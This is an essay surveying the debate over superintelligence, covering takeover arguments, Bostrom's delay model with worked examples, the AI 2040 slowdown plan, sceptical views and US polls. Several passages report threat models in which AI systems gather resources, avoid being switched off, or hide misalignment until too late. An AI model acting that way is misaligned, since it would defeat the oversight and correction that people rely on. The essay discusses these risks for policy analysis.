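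Yudkowsky and Soares argue that developers train a model until it behaves well on their tests, but don't write its goals and can't inspect them afterwards. Since almost any goal gives a system reason to gather resources and avoid being switched off, the two expect a conflict that people would lose, with no survivors to learn from the first failure.

The treaty would postpone superintelligence until adequate safeguards exist, potentially for decades. Bostrom notes in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026) that Yudkowsky and Soares also want to ban research into better AI algorithms, but that they seem to favour building superintelligence eventually. He adds that they suggest creating a team of genetically engineered geniuses to help people get through the transition safely.

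Amodei, who runs Anthropic, objects that the argument is too theoretical. In a passage that Haggstrom quotes in *Full speed ahead!*, he writes that people who don't build AI every day underestimate how often a neat story about its behaviour turns out to be wrong. Haggstrom, a Swedish mathematician, replies that nobody denied the complications, and that if Amodei's experience shows they will work out in humanity's favour, he should explain how. Amodei's objection counts against near-certainty of doom, but unpredictable behaviour is also a reason to doubt that developers can control their systems. The treaty's drafters don't rely on certainty either. They ask what governments should do if the chance of extinction were "only" 10%, though at 10% the benefits of building superintelligence matter much more to the decision than they would if doom were nearly certain.

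### The case for speed

The American technology investor Marc Andreessen made the best-known case for developing AI quickly in *The Techno-Optimist Manifesto* (2023). He believes that more technology can solve any material problem, so slowing AI leads to deaths that AI could have prevented. He likens these deaths to murder. People with similar views, known as accelerationists, dismiss the idea that superintelligence will inevitably destroy humanity, according to Semafor.

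The obvious objection is that only survivors enjoy the benefits. Andreessen doesn't say how much risk would be too much. Bostrom does give a figure, even though his 2014 book *Superintelligence* did much to spread fear of the technology. He compares building superintelligence to risky surgery for a disease that will otherwise kill the patient. About 170,000 people die every day, and everyone now alive will die within decades unless medicine changes radically.

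Bostrom's model counts only the expected years of life of people who already exist. He assumes that they have 40 years left on average. If superintelligence goes well, it cures ageing and keeps everyone's death rate at that of a healthy 20-year-old, for a life expectancy of about 1,400 years. If x is the probability that launching it kills everyone, launching now is better than never launching when

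(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40

This is true for any x below 97%. That limit depends heavily on the assumption that superintelligence would cure ageing. If it added only 20 years to the average life, the limit would be 33%.

A more realistic choice is between launching now and launching later. Bostrom assumes that safety research cuts the risk by a constant fraction each year, while one person in forty dies waiting. The best delay, in years, is

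t* = (1/r) × ln[p₀(m₀ + r) / (m₀ − m₁)]

Here p₀ is the risk of launching today, and m₀ and m₁ are the yearly death rates before and after a successful launch (1/40 and 1/1,400). The risk falls at rate r, which equals −ln(1 − g) if the risk falls by a fraction g each year. If the expression in square brackets is 1 or less, launching at once is best.

With a 50% risk, the best choice in the *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* model is to launch at once if research cuts the risk by 1% a year, wait 9.4 years if it cuts the risk by 10% a year, and wait 3.9 years if it halves the risk each year. Waiting achieves little when progress is very slow, and a short wait is enough when progress is fast. One entry in the paper's table appears to be wrong. It gives a wait of 14.3 years for a 95% risk that falls by 1% a year, the same as for an 80% risk, while the formula gives about 31 years.

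### What one more year of waiting is worth

A simpler calculation shows how people with the same fears can want opposite policies. Suppose Beatriz and Chen both think that launching superintelligence today would have a 20% chance of killing everyone. Beatriz expects safety research to cut that risk by a quarter each year, while Chen expects a cut of only a twentieth each year.

Launching now gives the average person 0.80 × 1,400 = 1,120 expected years. If Beatriz is right, waiting a year gives 0.975 × 0.85 × 1,400, or about 1,160, because 97.5% of people survive the year and the risk has fallen to 15%. If Chen is right, the risk falls only to 19%, and waiting gives 0.975 × 0.81 × 1,400, or about 1,106. Beatriz should therefore support a one-year pause and Chen should oppose it.

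In general, waiting another year pays if

p₀ − p₁ > h × (1 − p₁)

where p₁ is the risk a year from now and h is the chance of dying in the meantime. The left side is the fall in catastrophic risk. The right side is the chance of dying during the year and so missing a launch that would have succeeded. (This ignores the year of ordinary life that people get while waiting, which is worth less than a tenth of a percentage point.) Beatriz would wait three years, until the risk was about 8%.

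Each of the last three rows of the table changes one number in Beatriz's or Chen's calculation.

| Case | Risk now and in a year | Gain from waiting (points) | Loss from waiting (points) | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Beatriz | 20%, 15% | 5.0 | 2.1 | Wait |
| Chen | 20%, 19% | 1.0 | 2.0 | Launch |
| Beatriz's grandmother, with a 10% chance of dying this year | 20%, 15% | 5.0 | 8.5 | Launch |
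| Chen, using the world's actual death rate | 20%, 19% | 1.0 | 0.6 | Wait |
| Chen, counting future people | 20%, 19% | 1.0 | 0.1 | Wait |

The grandmother agrees with Beatriz on all the facts but still has reason to want a launch now. Bostrom says the same of people who are old, sick or poor, who have less to lose and less time to wait. If society gives extra weight to the worst off, as many ethical theories recommend, the best launch date is earlier.

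The row with the actual death rate points to a weakness in Bostrom's model. His 170,000 deaths a day come to about 62 million a year, or roughly 0.8% of the world's population, but the model uses a constant annual death rate of 2.5%. That rate gives the right average lifespan but puts too many of the deaths in the next few years, when most people are still far from old age. The model therefore exaggerates the harm of a short delay, by enough to reverse the answer in Chen's case.

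In the last row, Chen also cares about everyone who might live in the future. Deaths during the delay still count, but they are a tiny loss beside all the generations to come, so the chance that some other disaster ends humanity first matters most. If that chance is 0.1% a year, Chen should wait about 46 years, until the risk from superintelligence is just under 2%, but not until it reaches zero. Binder (2021), in *A simple model of AGI deployment risk*, was surprised by how easily a risk of a few percent could be a rational gamble for humanity.

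Bostrom's own refinements to his model can also reverse its result. With a 50% risk that falls by 1% a year, an immediate launch is best in the basic model. If people value each future year 3% less than the one before it, the centuries of extra life are worth less, and the best delay becomes 29 years. If life after superintelligence is also twice as good as life now, an immediate launch is again best.

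In a later version, safety research goes fastest just after AGI becomes available, because researchers can then study the real system. The best course in that version is often to hurry to AGI and then pause for months or a few years, which Bostrom sums up as "swift to harbor, slow to berth". He adds that the analysis doesn't by itself support any policy, partly because pauses can backfire in practice. Governments might exempt their armed forces, or development might move to less careful countries. Computing power might also build up during a pause and make progress explosive afterwards.

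### Who may take the gamble

Haggstrom's main objection to the model concerns consent, which he points out Bostrom never mentions. He thinks nobody should build superintelligence unless a solid majority of the world's population agrees. He also doubts that most people would accept even a 1% risk of dying in an AI disaster in exchange for living to 1,000. In the comments on his paper, Bostrom answered a similar complaint by saying that a patient can weigh up an operation and still have the final say. But building superintelligence would expose everyone to the risk, including people who had refused it.

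Another commenter argued that, by the same reasoning, every earlier generation should have gambled humanity's survival on a slim chance of immortality. Bostrom replied that concern for existing people is only one part of a plausible ethical view, and that governments spend far more on their current citizens than on people in the distant future. A third commenter cited research by Schubert and colleagues, in which participants did not find human extinction uniquely bad when asked in the plainest way. This suggests that Bostrom's focus on living people is less eccentric than his critics say, though it doesn't show that those people would accept the gamble themselves.

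### The plan to delay superintelligence until 2040

In July 2026 the AI Futures Project's *AI 2040* set out how the United States and China could agree to delay superintelligence from about 2030 to 2040. The project is a non-profit research group led by Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher. He and his co-authors call the plan a recommendation and give something like it a 5–20% chance of happening.

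Kokotajlo gave his reasons in an 80,000 Hours interview, *AI 2027’s author returns with a plan to change the ending*. His greatest fear is losing control of AI, followed by a few companies or leaders gaining enormous power, a world war, mass unemployment and misuse by criminals or terrorists. He thinks alignment is probably solvable, but not in a few months. A misaligned system might hide the problem until it was too late to fix, and developers might have to stop and restart training several times.

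Under the plan, governments would forbid AI companies to let automated research accelerate out of control, and companies would have to publish how they train their models. Slower progress and open research would let other companies and countries catch up, so nobody would have a decisive lead. Because computing power would build up during a pause, each side would place new data centres where the other could destroy them without killing anyone, for instance American ones in Mongolia and Chinese ones in Canada. If the deal collapsed, the race would restart from roughly where it had stopped.

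Even with the slowdown, the scenario involves rapid change. Companies pause development in the mid-2030s, once AI outperforms top human experts, but the economy grows by up to 100% a year and only 8% of Americans still have paid work by 2036–37. Kokotajlo puts the chance of total catastrophe at roughly 15% even if the plan goes ahead.

Bostrom's basic model gives a similar answer if the risk starts at 50% and falls by 10% a year. The best choice is then to wait 9.4 years and launch with a risk of about 19%. Kokotajlo thinks that losing control is more likely than not if the race continues, so he and Bostrom could hold nearly the same risk estimates. They differ more over when to slow down. Bostrom would often hurry to AGI and pause there, while Kokotajlo also wants to slow progress towards AGI, because he expects AI companies to automate their own research before anyone else has time to adapt.

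The most serious objection is political. One reader of the plan argued that politicians treat China and AI as separate issues, and that a government frightened enough to sign such a deal would probably take over the AI companies. Kokotajlo accepts that leaders may ignore the plan, but told Axios that it is still worth recommending what would be good. Publishing AI research also creates a technical problem, because if researchers found an algorithm efficient enough to run a superhuman system on ordinary computers, controls on large data centres would no longer be enough.

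### AI as a normal technology

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor reject the view of AI as a new species that will either save or destroy humanity. In *AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute in April 2025, they call AI "normal" in the sense that electricity and the internet are, which allows for huge effects.

Narayanan and Kapoor's forecast rests on the difference between inventing a method, turning it into products and getting people to adopt them. Narayanan's slides on their essay give language models as an example of invention and AI code editors as an example of a product. A model's high test score doesn't show that the product is useful, and organisations need years to change how they work. They also think control doesn't depend on alignment alone, since auditing, monitoring and fail-safes can limit what a system does.

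Narayanan and Kapoor therefore want governments to prioritise resilience, or the ability to cope with unexpected developments. In a passage that Wladawsky-Berger (2025) quotes, they warn that drastic measures against superintelligence would make things "much worse" if AI turns out to be a normal technology. Kokotajlo's plan, for example, would give governments extraordinary powers to prevent a danger that Narayanan and Kapoor think unlikely.

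Critics object to the word "normal". *Is AI as normal technology a misnomer* points out that machines able to replace people in most work would be unlike any earlier technology, even if they arrived gradually. *AI is not normal technology* accepts that the labour market may be recognisable in 2035, but argues that AI could change what it means to be human more than any previous invention. Both criticisms concern AI's eventual effects, while Narayanan and Kapoor's argument is mainly about how fast those effects will spread.

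Their recent statements leave more room for a sudden change. In July 2026 Narayanan, in *What will be left for us to work on?*, said that the framework is correct "unless and until" something like recursive self-improvement causes a break. He added that no laboratory milestone would suddenly put everyone out of work. In November Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, called advanced AI transformative and announced a research organisation that will study recursive self-improvement, among other subjects. They still expect human institutions to set the pace. But Yudkowsky and Kokotajlo fear the same break that Narayanan allows for, so the main dispute is now over how likely it is and whether slow institutions would contain it.

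### Predictions of slow progress in late 2026

Several predictions that AI would improve slowly have failed. A journalist for Quanta Magazine who began reporting on AI in mathematics in autumn 2025 expected its effect to be limited, but was surprised within months. In summer 2026 an unreleased OpenAI model solved ten major open problems, which Zvi lists in *OpenAI's Unreleased Model Astra Solves Ten Major Open Mathematics Problems*.

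Narayanan and Kapoor's essay has fared better because it is mainly about adoption. A proof shows what a model can do in a field where anyone can check the answer, but it is little evidence of how soon hospitals or courts will reorganise around AI. In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, they found it strange that disappointment with a single model, GPT-5, had won people over to their view. By the same standard, one impressive model shouldn't turn people against it. Their essay also made some predictions about AI's abilities, and *AI is not normal technology* expected those on forecasting and persuasion to fail. The critics seem to have been right about persuasion, as AI systems were out-arguing debate champions by mid-2026.

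Newport's *Superintelligence is a Fairy Tale. But Chasing It Can Still Cause Harm* (September 2026) claimed that Anthropic and OpenAI cannot build superintelligence and that many key innovations are still missing. This is hard to test, since nobody has built superintelligence and a missing innovation may become obvious only once someone has made it. But Kokotajlo notes that within a couple of years AI has overcome every barrier sceptics named, which is a reason to doubt the next barrier they name.

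Forecasts of rapid progress have also changed. In July, Kokotajlo's median date for the full automation of AI research was the end of 2028. On November 10, the AI Futures Project titled its latest update "Looks Like the Intelligence Explosion Will Happen in 2027 After All".

In *The Crazy AI People Are Directionally Correct*, Williams (2026) splits the superintelligence view into three predictions: AI will soon automate AI research, this will quickly produce superintelligence, and superintelligence will quickly transform the world. Each predicts both the direction of a change and its speed. The events of 2026 strongly support the prediction that AI is moving towards automating AI research, and they show that AI can improve very quickly at mathematics. They are much weaker evidence about how quickly superintelligence would transform the world, which Narayanan and Kapoor dispute most.

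### Who benefits from talk of superintelligence

A fifth group thinks the debate itself does harm. The computer scientist Timnit Gebru and the philosopher Émile Torres argued in 2024 that the pursuit of AGI grew out of a family of movements, including transhumanism and longtermism, whose roots they trace to twentieth-century eugenics. They also argued on engineering grounds that developers should build systems with defined uses, because nobody can properly test a machine that is supposed to do everything.

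Luccioni and LaCroix (2026), in *What Do We Mean When We Say 'F*ck AI'?*, argue that fear of AI benefits the companies that sell it. Sociologists describe a typical moral panic as one in which politicians and newspapers exaggerate the threat from an outsider group. In the panic over AI, Luccioni and LaCroix argue, the loudest warnings come from the people who sell the product. Warning that a technology could end civilisation also advertises its power, and executives use the threat to ask for money, energy and lighter environmental rules so that they can stay ahead of China. Luccioni and LaCroix add that "AI" covers many unrelated systems, and that treating it as a single being with a will of its own hides the people who decide what each system does, so even protesters who attack "AI" as a whole help the companies.

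Other commentators also object to how powerful people talk about superintelligence. In December 2025 O'Sullivan, in *The Politics Of Superintelligence*, accused technology leaders of presenting superintelligence as inevitable and themselves as the only people who can make it safe. In September 2026 President Trump told the United Nations that whoever wins "super intelligence" wins. Sinha then argued in *Artificial or ‘Super Intelligent’?* (2026) that such terms misdirect public concern and mislead lawmakers.

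A warning can be both self-serving and true. Samrat X and Sharma (2026), in *The men building AI want us to fear it*, suspect the executives' motives but think dismissing the danger could be catastrophic. Some of the fear is also much older than the companies, since Michie's colleagues were already divided over it in the early 1970s. Yudkowsky and Soares want a ban that would destroy the companies' main business, so their warnings are unlikely to be meant as advertising for it.

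The critics can reply that they need not settle whether superintelligence is possible, because companies benefit from talk of it either way and existing systems are already harming people. That is a good reason to examine executives' motives and regulate existing systems. There is less support for the claim that fear of superintelligence draws attention away from present harms. Luccioni and LaCroix themselves describe widespread opposition to data centres in the United States and temporary halts to their construction from New York to Thailand, while warnings about superintelligence were intensifying.

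### Where the disagreements lie

Evidence could settle some of these disputes. If AI automates most AI research, a sharp acceleration in progress would strengthen Kokotajlo's case, while no acceleration would strengthen Narayanan and Kapoor's. Kokotajlo and Yudkowsky both fear losing control of AI, but they disagree about who should work on preventing it. Kokotajlo hopes that vast numbers of honest, human-level AIs could solve alignment in a few years, whereas Yudkowsky and Soares would rather rely on smarter humans. The choice between these approaches depends largely on whether researchers can tell an honest AI from one that is pretending.

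No experiment can show whether a grandmother's chance of a cure justifies a risk to her grandchildren, or whether people alive now owe anything to people who may never exist. Andreessen and Bostrom give deaths caused by delaying AI about the same weight as deaths caused by AI. Haggstrom objects to anyone imposing the risk without consent, and would presumably still object if a good outcome were likely. Luccioni and LaCroix give more weight to harms that people already suffer than to a catastrophe that may never happen.

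Some apparent clashes of values may be disagreements about a fact that nobody has measured. Beatriz and Chen hold the same values and fear the same disaster equally, and disagree only about how quickly safety research reduces the risk. The large surveys of AI researchers asked how likely a catastrophe is, but not how much another year of safety research would reduce that chance. Even someone with an accurate estimate of the danger would need that second number to decide whether to want a pause.

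## Opinion polls in the United States

Most Americans want AI to develop more slowly and under stricter rules, and nearly three quarters are at least somewhat concerned that it could threaten human survival. Answers lean the same way across many question wordings. How far people want restrictions to go is much less certain. The share who seem to favour stopping the most advanced work ranges from 30% to 64%, depending on the question. Very few voters rank AI among their most important issues.

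### Five polls from September 2026

Five polls appeared within a few weeks of two unusually public warnings. An Anthropic researcher resigned and accused the company of gambling with people's lives, and Amodei called on the leading American companies to slow down together. *The Majority of Americans Are Now Terrified of AI* (Landymore, 2026) describes both events and a Politico poll from the same month. CBS News published *Will AI harm humans?* on September 18. AP-NORC, a polling centre run by the Associated Press and the research organisation NORC, conducted its interviews in the last week of September (Labow, 2026, *Most adults think AI is developing too fast*). Quinnipiac University Poll published *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) on September 30. The communications firm Bryson Gillette polled voters at about the same time (Mousicos, 2026, *Superintelligent AI Could Impact How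 US Citizens Vote Next Week*).

| Pollster | Date | Sample | Subject of the question | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Politico | September | Over 2,000 adults | Chance that advanced AI could destroy humanity | About two thirds said at least "moderate" |
| CBS News | Published September 18 | US adults | What to do about AI development | Most would slow it but not stop it |
| AP-NORC | September 24–28 | 2,140 adults | Speed of AI development in the US | 64% too fast, 27% about right, 8% too slow |
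| Quinnipiac University Poll | Published September 30 | US adults | Concern that future AI systems could potentially threaten human survival | 38% very concerned, 35% somewhat, 14% not so concerned, 11% not at all |
| Bryson Gillette | End of September | 1,000 registered voters | Companies building superintelligent AI | 58% opposed |

AP-NORC's sample is among the most trustworthy because it came from a panel that NORC recruits by random sampling. Its margin of error is 2.9 percentage points, which is too small to cast doubt on the majority who answered "too fast".

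But AP-NORC's question doesn't mention superintelligence or danger, and people can think AI is moving too fast for many reasons. For *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast*, Ortutay and Sanders (2026) interviewed a 58-year-old truck driver in Minnesota whose main worry is driverless trucks on the motorway day and night. About eight in ten adults in the same poll thought it extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control, and about as many said the same about protecting workers. The 64% therefore includes people who fear for their jobs and have never thought about superintelligence. Of the five results in the table, only Bryson Gillette's mentions superintelligence by name.

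### How the options change the answer

Quinnipiac asked what American AI companies should do about the pace of development and offered four options. Thirty percent chose to stop developing powerful AI systems until their safety can be evaluated, and 47% chose to slow down. The remaining 23% chose one of the other two options or had no opinion. Campaigners for a pause can accurately cite the poll as showing that 77% of Americans want to slow or stop AI, while opponents can cite the 70% who did not choose to stop.

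Politico's poll gave people a blunter choice between pausing AI development outright, because AI is now advanced enough, and continuing to build powerful AI for its potential benefits. Forty-eight percent chose the pause, 18 points more than favored stopping in Quinnipiac's poll the same month.

Such a gap can appear without anyone changing their mind. In a group of 100 Americans matching Quinnipiac's result, 30 would favor stopping, 47 slowing down and 23 neither. If a poll offered only a pause or full speed ahead, the 47 would not have their preferred option. If 18 of them chose the pause, support for it would rise from 30% to 48%. The missing middle option could explain the whole gap, but it may not, because the real polls also differed in wording and respondents.

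In a Fox News poll in December 2025, eight in ten voters preferred a careful approach to AI development to manage potential risks, and two in ten preferred rapid progress to stay ahead of countries like China (Balara 2025, *Voters say go slow on AI development*). The poll gave voters only these two options. Few people object to being careful, and a voter who was happy with the present speed could easily have picked that answer.

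| Answer | Main alternatives | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Stop until safety can be evaluated (Quinnipiac) | Slow down, and two other options | 30% |
| Pause development (Politico) | Continue because of the benefits | 48% |
| AI is developing too fast (AP-NORC) | About right, too slow | 64% |
| Stop or slow down (Quinnipiac, two answers combined) | Two other options | 77% |
| Develop AI carefully (Fox News) | Develop it rapidly to stay ahead of China | 80% |

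The AP-NORC figure is lower than the 77% who told Quinnipiac they wanted to slow or stop AI, although anyone who wants AI to slow down should presumably think it is going too fast. AP-NORC offered the answer "about right", which is comfortable for people without a strong view. Fox News' *Blue-collar jobs among those least threatened by artificial intelligence* describes a similar question about the use of AI, with almost the same result. Six in ten voters said it was moving too quickly, three in ten thought the pace was right and 6% said it was too slow.

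Pollsters can also shape a result after the survey, by choosing which answers to add together. The Institute for Family Studies (2026) asked registered voters whether they saw AI as "a big threat", "concerning", "intriguing" or "exciting". It reports that 71% hold a negative view, combining the 36% who chose "a big threat" with the 35% who chose "concerning". Someone who finds AI both alarming and wonderful could reasonably have chosen either "concerning", which counts as negative, or "intriguing", which counts as positive.

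Support for safety rules is even broader than support for slowing down. In Quinnipiac's September poll, 86% wanted AI companies to be required to meet independent safety standards even if this slowed development, and 9% were opposed. AI Policy Institute's *The AI Safety Majority* (2026) found that 86% of 1,007 likely voters wanted a guaranteed off switch for the most powerful systems. The off switch result is weaker evidence because an off switch seems to have no downside, whereas Quinnipiac's question mentioned slower development.

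The usual objection to slowing down, and President Trump's reason for rejecting it, is that China would take the lead. The public seems less persuaded by this than politicians are. International Business Times' *Almost Three In Four of Americans Fear AI Could Threaten Human Survival* (2026) reports another result from the Quinnipiac poll, in which 81% called safety more important than staying at the forefront of AI innovation and 14% chose innovation. In AP-NORC's poll, slightly fewer than half rated competition with China as highly important, far fewer than said the same of human control. However, staying at the forefront of innovation is a rather abstract goal, and people might answer differently if the question described a Chinese military lead.

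### Questions about superintelligence itself

Bryson Gillette defined superintelligent AI as AI smarter than humans at nearly everything, including scientific research, strategy and persuasion. Of the voters it polled, 58% opposed companies building it, and 61% expected humans to keep little or no control over it. The overlap between these groups could be as small as 19% of voters, since 58 and 61 add up to 119. Many opponents could therefore have reasons other than expecting a loss of control, such as concern about jobs or dislike of the companies.

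The same firm had run a larger survey a year earlier for the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns against building superintelligence. For *Opinions on Advanced AI Development* (2025), Bryson Gillette reached 2,000 adults by text message and through an online panel between September 29 and October 5, 2025. Respondents answered questions about the benefits and risks of advanced AI before giving an overall position. The institute announced that 64% thought superhuman AI should not be developed until it is proven safe and controllable, or should never be developed, and that only 5% supported fast development without regulation.

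The sponsor's aims are a reason to look closely at how it presented the results, though they don't make the survey wrong. The 64% includes both people who would accept superhuman AI as soon as it was proven safe and people who would never accept it, and these groups want different laws. "Proven safe" is also a much stricter condition than Quinnipiac's "until their safety can be evaluated", because developers could evaluate a system and find it dangerous. The two questions also offered different choices, and the later one went only to registered voters, so the drop from 64% in 2025 to 58% in 2026 doesn't show that opposition has weakened.

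Over a longer period, opposition has probably grown. In the survey behind the 2019 chapter on high-level machine intelligence, only 27% opposed developing such machines, and 42% took neither side. If wording alone explained the rise to 58%, about three quarters of the uncommitted group must already have been leaning against development, which is possible but unlikely. Bryson Gillette's question mentioned companies, which are now much better known, so some of the change may be a reaction to them.

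### Extinction, misuse and rogue systems

Quinnipiac asked whether future AI systems "could potentially threaten" human survival. A person who thinks this has a one in fifty chance of happening may well be concerned, so the finding that 73% are concerned doesn't mean that 73% expect humans to die out.

Polls get lower figures when they ask how likely a catastrophe is. Jain's *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care* reports a survey of 3,008 registered voters from May 29 to June 3, 2026, in which 27% called human extinction because of AI likely. In Politico's September poll, 17% were "almost certain" that AI could wipe out humanity, while 22% saw a very small risk or none. The 17% may not all expect this to happen, since someone can be almost certain that AI *could* destroy humanity without thinking it will. Together, these polls suggest that perhaps a quarter of Americans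 expect a catastrophe, about as many dismiss the idea, and the rest take it seriously as a possibility.

When Quinnipiac asked people which concerned them more, 52% chose humans using AI to harm humanity, 33% chose autonomous AI agents, and 12% had no opinion. Researchers in the University College London survey were also more concerned about human misuse of AI than about autonomous AI.

A poll that makes people choose between two fears does not show how many have both. CBS News found that most Americans worry that AI models will act on their own to harm people, so many of the 52% who were more worried about people misusing AI presumably share that fear. The ranking still matters for policy, because rules on who may use a powerful model, and for what, would address the more common fear but do little about a system that escapes its developers' control.

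Distrust of AI companies has not led most people to dismiss the companies' warnings. Quinnipiac found that 45% of Americans have no trust in the leaders of AI companies, another 29% don't have much, and 3% have a lot. Yet only 26% in Politico's poll thought that those leaders were warning of extinction as a marketing stunt. This counts against the view of Luccioni, LaCroix and other critics that alarming talk about AI is mainly advertising. If it is advertising, it has persuaded many people that AI is dangerous without persuading them to trust the companies that make it.

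### Daily use and hope for medicine

Many Americans who use AI still worry about it. In August 2026, Rutgers University's *Americans Use Artificial Intelligence, but They Don’t Want It in Charge* reported that 48% of people who use AI every day are worried about it. In March 2026, the Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age of Artificial Intelligence* reported that Americans were using AI more while their views of it grew more negative.

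People can rationally use AI while wanting its development slowed. An accountant who gives up a chatbot that saves her an hour a day does not slow the development of superintelligence. If she thinks the whole industry should slow down, she needs a rule that binds everyone, and she may as well use the chatbot until there is one. Some uses of AI are also too ordinary to affect anyone's opinion of the technology. In a February survey by the Pew Research Center (2026), 11% of adults said they had a thermostat that uses AI. A respondent who says that AI does more good than harm could be thinking of household uses like this one.

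In Quinnipiac's September poll, too, some Americans were both hopeful and fearful about AI. Of those polled, 73% were concerned about human survival and 34% expected AI to do more good than harm in their daily lives, so between 7% and 34% must have held both views.

The University of Wisconsin–Madison (2026) found the clearest evidence of mixed feelings when it asked how AI in science and technology would change humanity. 65.9% of respondents agreed at least somewhat that it would "allow humanity to push beyond its current limits", and 64.4% agreed that it would become too difficult to say what is human and what is not, so at least three in ten agreed with both. Almost half (49.5%) rejected the view that creating AI would be wrong whatever its benefits, but only 35.6% thought that it would be irresponsible not to create it. Many Americans apparently consider AI permissible without thinking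 that anyone has a duty to build it.

Medicine is the most common source of hope about AI. CBS News reported optimism about scientific advances and concern about jobs in its September poll. The CBS News (2026) poll from May had found the same combination among 2,064 adults. In that poll, 65% expected AI to reduce the number of jobs and 18% expected it to increase them, but 71% believed that AI companies were trying to achieve scientific and medical advances. The last question was about the companies' aims, so people who believed this may not expect the companies to succeed.

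People who hope AI will cure diseases such as Alzheimer's may not expect it to improve treatment at their local clinic, or want it to answer the phone there. In April 2025, Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2025) listed medical advances as an area where Americans expected AI to help. Americans were divided when asked in March 2026 about AI's impact on health care, which covers insurers' decisions and doctors' time as well as new drugs.

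### Party, age and sex

Democrats are more likely than Republicans to want AI to slow down, but the parties differ much less over its dangers. AP-NORC found that 76% of Democrats and 54% of Republicans think AI is developing too fast. In Politico's poll, 70% of people who had voted for Kamala Harris in 2024 and 60% of Trump voters saw at least a moderate risk that AI could destroy humanity. Equal shares of the two groups were almost certain of it. The gap was wider on policy. A pause had the support of 58% of Harris voters and 44% of Trump voters, while 28% of Harris voters and 40% of Trump voters wanted to continue for the sake of the benefits.

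Even among Trump voters, slightly more people wanted to pause AI development than to continue it. AP-NORC found that Democrats and Republicans gave similar priority to human control, protecting workers and promoting innovation. They differed on environmental harm and competition with other countries, which the parties already disagreed about before AI became an issue.

Confidence in AI has followed party loyalty. In late 2024, Rutgers found that 56% of Democrats and 45% of Republicans were confident that AI would act in the public interest. By August 2026, the figures were 44% for Democrats and 56% for Republicans, while overall confidence had barely changed, at 46%. If people had been responding to what AI can do, both parties should have moved in the same direction. The likeliest explanation is the change of president in January 2025. Trump favours rapid development, which gave Republicans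 a reason to trust AI more and Democrats a reason to trust it less. The reversal had little effect on demand for strict regulation, which 62% of Democrats and 57% of Republicans still wanted.

Neither party has a clear advantage on AI. AP-NORC found that 23% of adults trust the Democrats more on the issue and 21% trust the Republicans more, while 39% trust neither party to do a good job. Thirty-one percent approved of Trump's handling of AI.

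The effect of age on attitudes to AI depends on the question. Fox News found that voters aged 65 and over were more likely than those under 30 to say that AI use is moving too fast. Women were also more likely to say this than men, and White voters more likely than others. Quinnipiac's March poll found that seven in ten Americans expected AI to cut jobs, with Generation Z the most pessimistic. Gallup reported in 2026 that attitudes to AI had become less positive after two years of improvement, and that young adults' views of its overall impact and its effect on jobs had worsened most. People starting their careers have more to lose from automation than retirees, and are also more likely to depend on AI tools already.

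### How opinion has changed

In 2021, the Pew Research Center found that 37% of Americans were more concerned than excited about the growing use of AI in daily life. When Pew repeated the question, the share was 38% in 2022 and rose to 52% in 2023, after ChatGPT appeared. It then stayed about the same, at 51% in 2024 and 50% in 2025.

Other pollsters recorded a second decline in the year to spring 2026. In March 2026, the Quinnipiac University Poll (2026) repeated several questions from April 2025. The share expecting AI to do more harm than good in education rose from 54% to 64%. The share who thought the government was not doing enough to regulate AI rose from 69% to 74%, and the share who thought businesses were not open enough about their use of AI rose from 73% to 76%.

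Not all of these changes are large enough to trust. Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) gives a useful benchmark. Annenberg put the same core questions to separate national samples of 1,330 and 1,320 adults in early and mid-2026. Its first sample had a design effect of 1.68, meaning that weighting and other features of the design increased the random error as if the sample were smaller by that factor. For an evenly divided question, the smallest difference between two such samples that chance is unlikely to explain is

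1.96 × √(1.68 × 0.25 × (1/1,330 + 1/1,320)) ≈ 4.9 percentage points

By that standard, the 10-point change on education is real, the 5-point change on regulation is borderline, and the 3-point change on business could easily be noise.

The alarming news of September 2026 seems to have had little effect on how people judge AI in their own lives. Quinnipiac found that 53% expected AI to do more harm than good in their day-to-day lives, little changed from March, so most of the worsening in opinion came before the resignation and Amodei's call for a slowdown. Fear for human survival may have changed more, because people can hear about rogue AI agents on the news without changing their opinion of the chatbot on their phone.

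### Experts and the public

AI experts in the United States are far more hopeful about AI than the general public, but the two groups are about equally keen on regulating it. For *How the U.S. Public and AI Experts View Artificial Intelligence* (2025), the Pew Research Center surveyed 5,410 adults and 1,013 AI experts living in the United States in the second half of 2024. It found the experts through the programmes of AI conferences.

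| View | Experts | Public |
|---|---|---|
| AI will have a positive effect on the country over the next 20 years | 56% | 17% |
| More excited than concerned about AI in daily life | 47% | 11% |
| AI will lead to fewer jobs over the next 20 years | 39% | 64% |
| More worried that the government will regulate AI too little than too much | 56% | 58% |

Experts may be more optimistic than the public because they know more about AI. But knowledge may not be the whole explanation, since 63% of the male experts expected AI to have a positive effect on the country, compared with 36% of the female experts. People who like AI are also more likely to work in the field, and people who work in it often profit from its success. All three explanations could be partly true, and a survey taken at one time can't separate them.

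No pollster has asked researchers and voters the same question about extinction, but a rough comparison is possible. The researchers who answered AI Impacts in 2023 gave an extremely bad outcome a 9% probability on average. At most 18% of them can have answered 50% or higher, because a larger share would have pushed the average above 9% even if everyone else had answered zero. In Jain's poll, 27% of voters called extinction from AI likely, which in ordinary English means more than 50%. A larger share of voters than of researchers therefore seems to think disaster is probable. However, the researchers answered three years earlier and may have become more worried since.

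Researchers and the public agree more on what to do about AI than on what they expect to happen. Most researchers in the November 2026 survey wanted to slow or stop frontier development, as did 77% of respondents to Quinnipiac's poll.

### How firm these opinions are

Nearly everyone polled by telephone or online gives an answer, even if they had never considered the question before. Only about 2% of Quinnipiac's respondents did not say how concerned they were about human survival. Rutgers found a gap between what people know about AI and what they think they know, so some of the confident answers are probably based on little knowledge.

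In 2023 polls, most US adults supported pausing AI research across several wordings of the question, though more neutral wording lowered support. After an open letter called for a pause, YouGov tried several versions of the question and found 58–61% in favour and 19–23% against. A more neutrally worded survey of 2,444 adults the same year found 51% in favour, 25% against and 20% neutral.

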